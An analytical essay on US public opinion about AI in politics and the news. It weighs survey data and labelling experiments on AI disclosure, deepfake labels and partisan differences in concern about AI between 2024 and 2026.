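If most people want AI content labelled and many think less of anything that carries a label, a candidate who admits to using AI loses support, while one who hides it loses support only if someone finds out. If being found out lost a candidate twice as much support as an honest label, hiding it would still lose less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one in two. Newspapers face the same choice with their articles.

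Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found both attitudes in a single sample of 1,000 adults in May 2026. It reports that 73.7% said campaigns should always have to disclose when they use AI for their messages. It also reports that 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write things like websites and advertisements, while 11% said they would be more likely to. The 73.7% and 44.7% add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers, and as many as 44.7% could have.

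The two answers are consistent, since people who want ingredients listed on food often want to avoid some of them. But if labels are voluntary, the people with the most to lose will leave them off, and readers may then assume that a person made anything unlabelled. A legal requirement would help honest campaigns only if somebody could catch those that break it.

Pew's scenarios may also exaggerate the penalty for using AI. Respondents imagine learning about the AI after the speech, so some of the 71% may have been reacting to feeling fooled by the candidate. A candidate who mentioned the AI at the start might lose less support. Pew could test this by telling a random half of its respondents about the AI before they imagine the speech.

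### What labels do

California passed a law in 2024 with disclosure rules for AI-made pictures, video and audio, and the European Union requires labels on some kinds of AI media. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how such labels affect what people believe, in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023.

Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image that had circulated online. A randomly chosen group saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, "like" it or otherwise respond to it. After an unrelated task to distract them, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

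In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect that would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief in the unlabelled group to roughly the 44th. A label saying that someone had altered, manipulated or fabricated the image lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that combined the AI notice with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, to about the 37th percentile.

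The AI notice on its own made little difference to whether people said they would share the post or respond to it. This may be because people share pictures they find funny or that support their side, whether or not they believe them. A plain AI label might therefore do little to stop a fake from spreading.

All the images in the experiments were misleading, so more doubt was always an improvement. They can't show whether labels also make people doubt things that are true, but Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels did. Calling a headline AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, whether it was true or false, because they assumed AI had written the whole story. A newspaper that used AI for part of an accurate article and said so could therefore lose readers' trust. A label that warns of misleading content avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide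 what is misleading.

Labels also don't help with fakes that don't carry them. Steve Kramer was very unlikely to disclose at the start of the New Hampshire call that the voice was AI, so phone companies or platforms would have to detect fakes like that themselves. If they catch only some, voters may trust the rest more because they have no label. The experiments couldn't test this because each person saw only one post.

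## Do Republicans and Democrats agree, and has the agreement lasted?

In August and September 2024, Republicans and Democrats gave much the same answers about AI in the campaign and in the news. The first two rows of the table below come from Pew Research Center's campaign survey, and the other three come from its news survey, run two weeks earlier. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

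| View in 2024 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI falsehoods in the campaign | 56% | 58% |
| AI will be used mostly for bad purposes in the campaign | 41% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 67% | 68% |
| AI will harm the news people get | 54% | 49% |
| AI would write a news story better than journalists | 21% | 18% |

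Roughly 2,300 people from each party answered the campaign questions. With groups of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points:

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 2,300 ) ≈ 0.029

Weighting raises the margin of error on the difference between the parties to nearly 4 points, if the design effect of 1.8 also holds within each party. The gap between 56% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats could therefore easily be chance. The parties may still have differed, since the true share who were worried could have been as much as 6 points higher among Democrats or 2 points higher among Republicans. Even a 6-point gap would be small compared with the 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults.

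The 5-point gap on harm to the news is less likely to be due to chance, so Republicans were probably a little more pessimistic on that question.

### Where the parties differed in 2024

Democrats were more likely than Republicans (84% to 72%) to say that technology companies are responsible for preventing the misuse of their platforms to influence elections. The gap was wider in the summer of 2020, when 64% of Republicans said so. In both parties, most had little or no confidence that the companies would prevent it (80% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats). In 2018, 72% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats felt that way, so confidence fell more among Democrats.

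The parties were much further apart on the news. Republicans tend to trust national news organisations far less than Democrats do, and they had a worse time following the campaign. Shearer, Lipka and colleagues (2024), in *Americans’ Views of 2024 Election News*, reported on a Pew survey of 9,680 adults from 16 to 22 September:

| Experience of election news | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
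| Saw inaccurate news extremely or very often | 51% | 24% |
| Found it difficult to tell what was true | 61% | 42% |
| Found it easy to get reliable information | 29% | 52% |
| Thought the media were covering the election well | 39% | 77% |

About the same share of Republicans (70%) and Democrats (71%) were following news about the candidates closely, so attention doesn't explain why Republicans were finding more errors. But their news sources differed. CNN was at least a minor source of political news for 72% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, and Fox News was for 32% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans.

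Respondents decided for themselves what counted as inaccurate, so the 51% and 24% partly measure how much people distrust the media. Another result from the same survey supports this reading. Republicans and Democrats reported hearing inaccurate election information from people they knew at about the same rate. If Republicans were simply quicker to call things false, they should have reported a higher rate there too.

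### Who spreads the falsehoods, and who should judge them

In its question about AI falsehoods, Pew mentioned "people or organizations" trying to influence the election but didn't name any. A Republican who distrusts the news might have pictured a television network passing on a fake video of Trump. A Democrat might have pictured Trump posting fake pictures of Taylor Swift's fans. Both could have answered "very concerned" because each feared the other's side.

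Pew's survey can't show how common this was, but later polls make it plausible. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 66% of Republicans said the Democratic Party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 73% of Democrats said the same of the Republican Party's.

The parties also disagree about what threatens elections in general. In *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), Marist Poll asked people to pick the biggest threat from a list. Among Republicans, 57% chose voter fraud, while Democrats most often chose voter suppression (41%). In a 2026 Gallup poll, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about having enough information to make good decisions, but 77% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were concerned about political leaders pressuring election officials to change the outcome.

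Republicans and Democrats who agree that AI falsehoods are a problem may still disagree about what to do, because somebody has to decide which videos and stories are false. Journalists do much of this work now, and many Republicans don't trust them. The parties also differ on which governments they trust to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

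Social media companies could make these decisions, and in 2024 most people in both parties said they were responsible for preventing misuse. But in a June 2026 Pew survey, 69% of Americans said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, and 55% said the same of news organisations (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). Only 6% thought social media companies had too little. St. Aubin notes that Republicans and Democrats differ in these views. A company that removed a candidate's video because it looked like a deepfake would be using the kind of power that people object to.

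### Democrats become the warier party

The parties' agreement in 2024 came while their overall views of AI were converging. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say "more concerned" in both 2021 and 2023. By June 2025, the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

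Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republican concern also rose at first, but then fell from about 59% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The parties were about equally concerned in 2025 because Democratic concern was overtaking Republican concern, so the agreement was unlikely to last.

In 2026, Democrats were warier than Republicans on several questions. The first four rows below come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a February survey of 5,119 adults. The last row comes from a separate Pew Research Center write-up.

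| View in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |
| AI will be bad for society over the next 20 years | 37% | 43% |
| AI will be bad for them personally over the next 20 years | 29% | 33% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 68% | 75% |

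In 2024, 70% of Republicans and about 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in government regulation of AI, but Democrats are now the less confident party. On companies, the parties did not differ meaningfully before and now differ by 12 points. They differ less on what AI will do to society and to people's own lives, and one of those gaps, at 4 points, is only just larger than chance would explain.

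In its headline for the jobs result, Pew says Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about both AI and its effect on jobs. The gap in general concern may be modest, because 52% nationally were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up only 2 points in a year. If the parties are about equal in size, a gap of more than about 4 points would mean that Republicans had become less concerned since 2025.

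### Do they still agree about election falsehoods?

In March 2026, Marist Poll (2026) asked 1,591 adults a question similar to Pew's from 2024, about how likely it was that political content made by AI would spread misinformation about the November 2026 elections. Among registered voters, 81% of Republicans, 86% of Democrats and 88% of independents said it was likely or very likely. The 5-point gap between Republicans and Democrats could be chance, since the poll included about 490 Republicans and 530 Democrats.

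Republicans and Democrats still agree that AI misinformation is coming, but Democrats were more certain. Among Democrats, 55% said it was "very likely", compared with 42% of Republicans. That 13-point gap is larger than the roughly 7 points that chance would explain.

Unlike Pew, Marist leaves independents who lean towards a party out of its party figures. This could exaggerate the gap by keeping only the firmest partisans. But Marist also reports results by 2024 vote, which brings in many independents, and the gap between voters is wider, with 60% of Harris voters and 42% of Trump voters saying "very likely".

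It is harder to say whether that gap is new, because Marist asked what people expected, while Pew asked how concerned they were. The parties might have differed in the same way on Marist's question in 2024. In addition, nearly half of Marist's respondents came from online panels, which are usually opt-in. The poll is decent evidence that the broad agreement lasted into 2026, but much weaker evidence that it has begun to break down.

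### Why the parties may have moved

The most obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and by March Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did. Pew worded that question differently from the one about confidence, so the percentages aren't comparable. But the parties had switched places within about ten weeks, which is too soon for changes in AI itself to explain it.

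The same thing happened to trust in government on subjects that have nothing to do with AI. AP-NORC has asked since 2020 how much people trust federal agencies for information about the government. The share with at least moderate trust was:

- **Republicans:** 48% in 2020, 26% in 2024 and 49% in 2026
- **Democrats:** 56% in 2020, 72% in 2024 and 41% in 2026

Republican trust fell while Joe Biden was president and then returned almost exactly to where it had been under Trump. I find this a convincing explanation for the parties' swap on government regulation, though nobody appears to have tested it directly on AI.

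The change of president explains general concern about AI less well. Most of the rise among Democrats, from 31% to 46%, came between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president. Concern also rose among Republicans in those years, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 better explains a rise in both parties. The change of president fits the later fall among Republicans better, but Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys can't show whether that fall began before or after the election.

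Companies are also harder to explain, because control of them didn't change in January 2025 as control of the government did. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of corporate reputations, but that their views differed widely by 2026. It links the split to an administration that favours AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. That explanation requires Democrats to see the companies as allies of the president, which the timing alone doesn't show.

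Voters may also be following politicians. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that views on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines, with Democrats mostly wanting more safeguards and Republicans mostly favouring a hands-off approach. This explanation is also untested, and politicians could instead be following voters. Politicians also sent mixed signals until recently. In the summer of 2025, after Republican concern had already fallen, 99 senators voted down a proposal to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

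In a University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Fortune (2026), majorities of both parties said the government should do more to regulate AI, though the majority was smaller among Republicans (53%) than among Democrats (about 73%).

Experience with chatbots probably doesn't explain the partisan gap, because 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them in February 2026. Fear of losing work might matter more. Konduparty reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey from June 2026 in which 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. That 14-point gap is twice the gap on whether AI will reduce jobs in general. Democrats may be more likely to do the office work that AI can do, or they may be gloomier about the economy while Trump is president.

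People also change parties, which complicates all these comparisons. If Republicans who worried about AI became Democrats after 2023, concern would fall in one party and rise in the other without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pew's published party figures don't separate people who switched parties from people who changed their views, though Pew could do this because it surveys many of the same people year after year.
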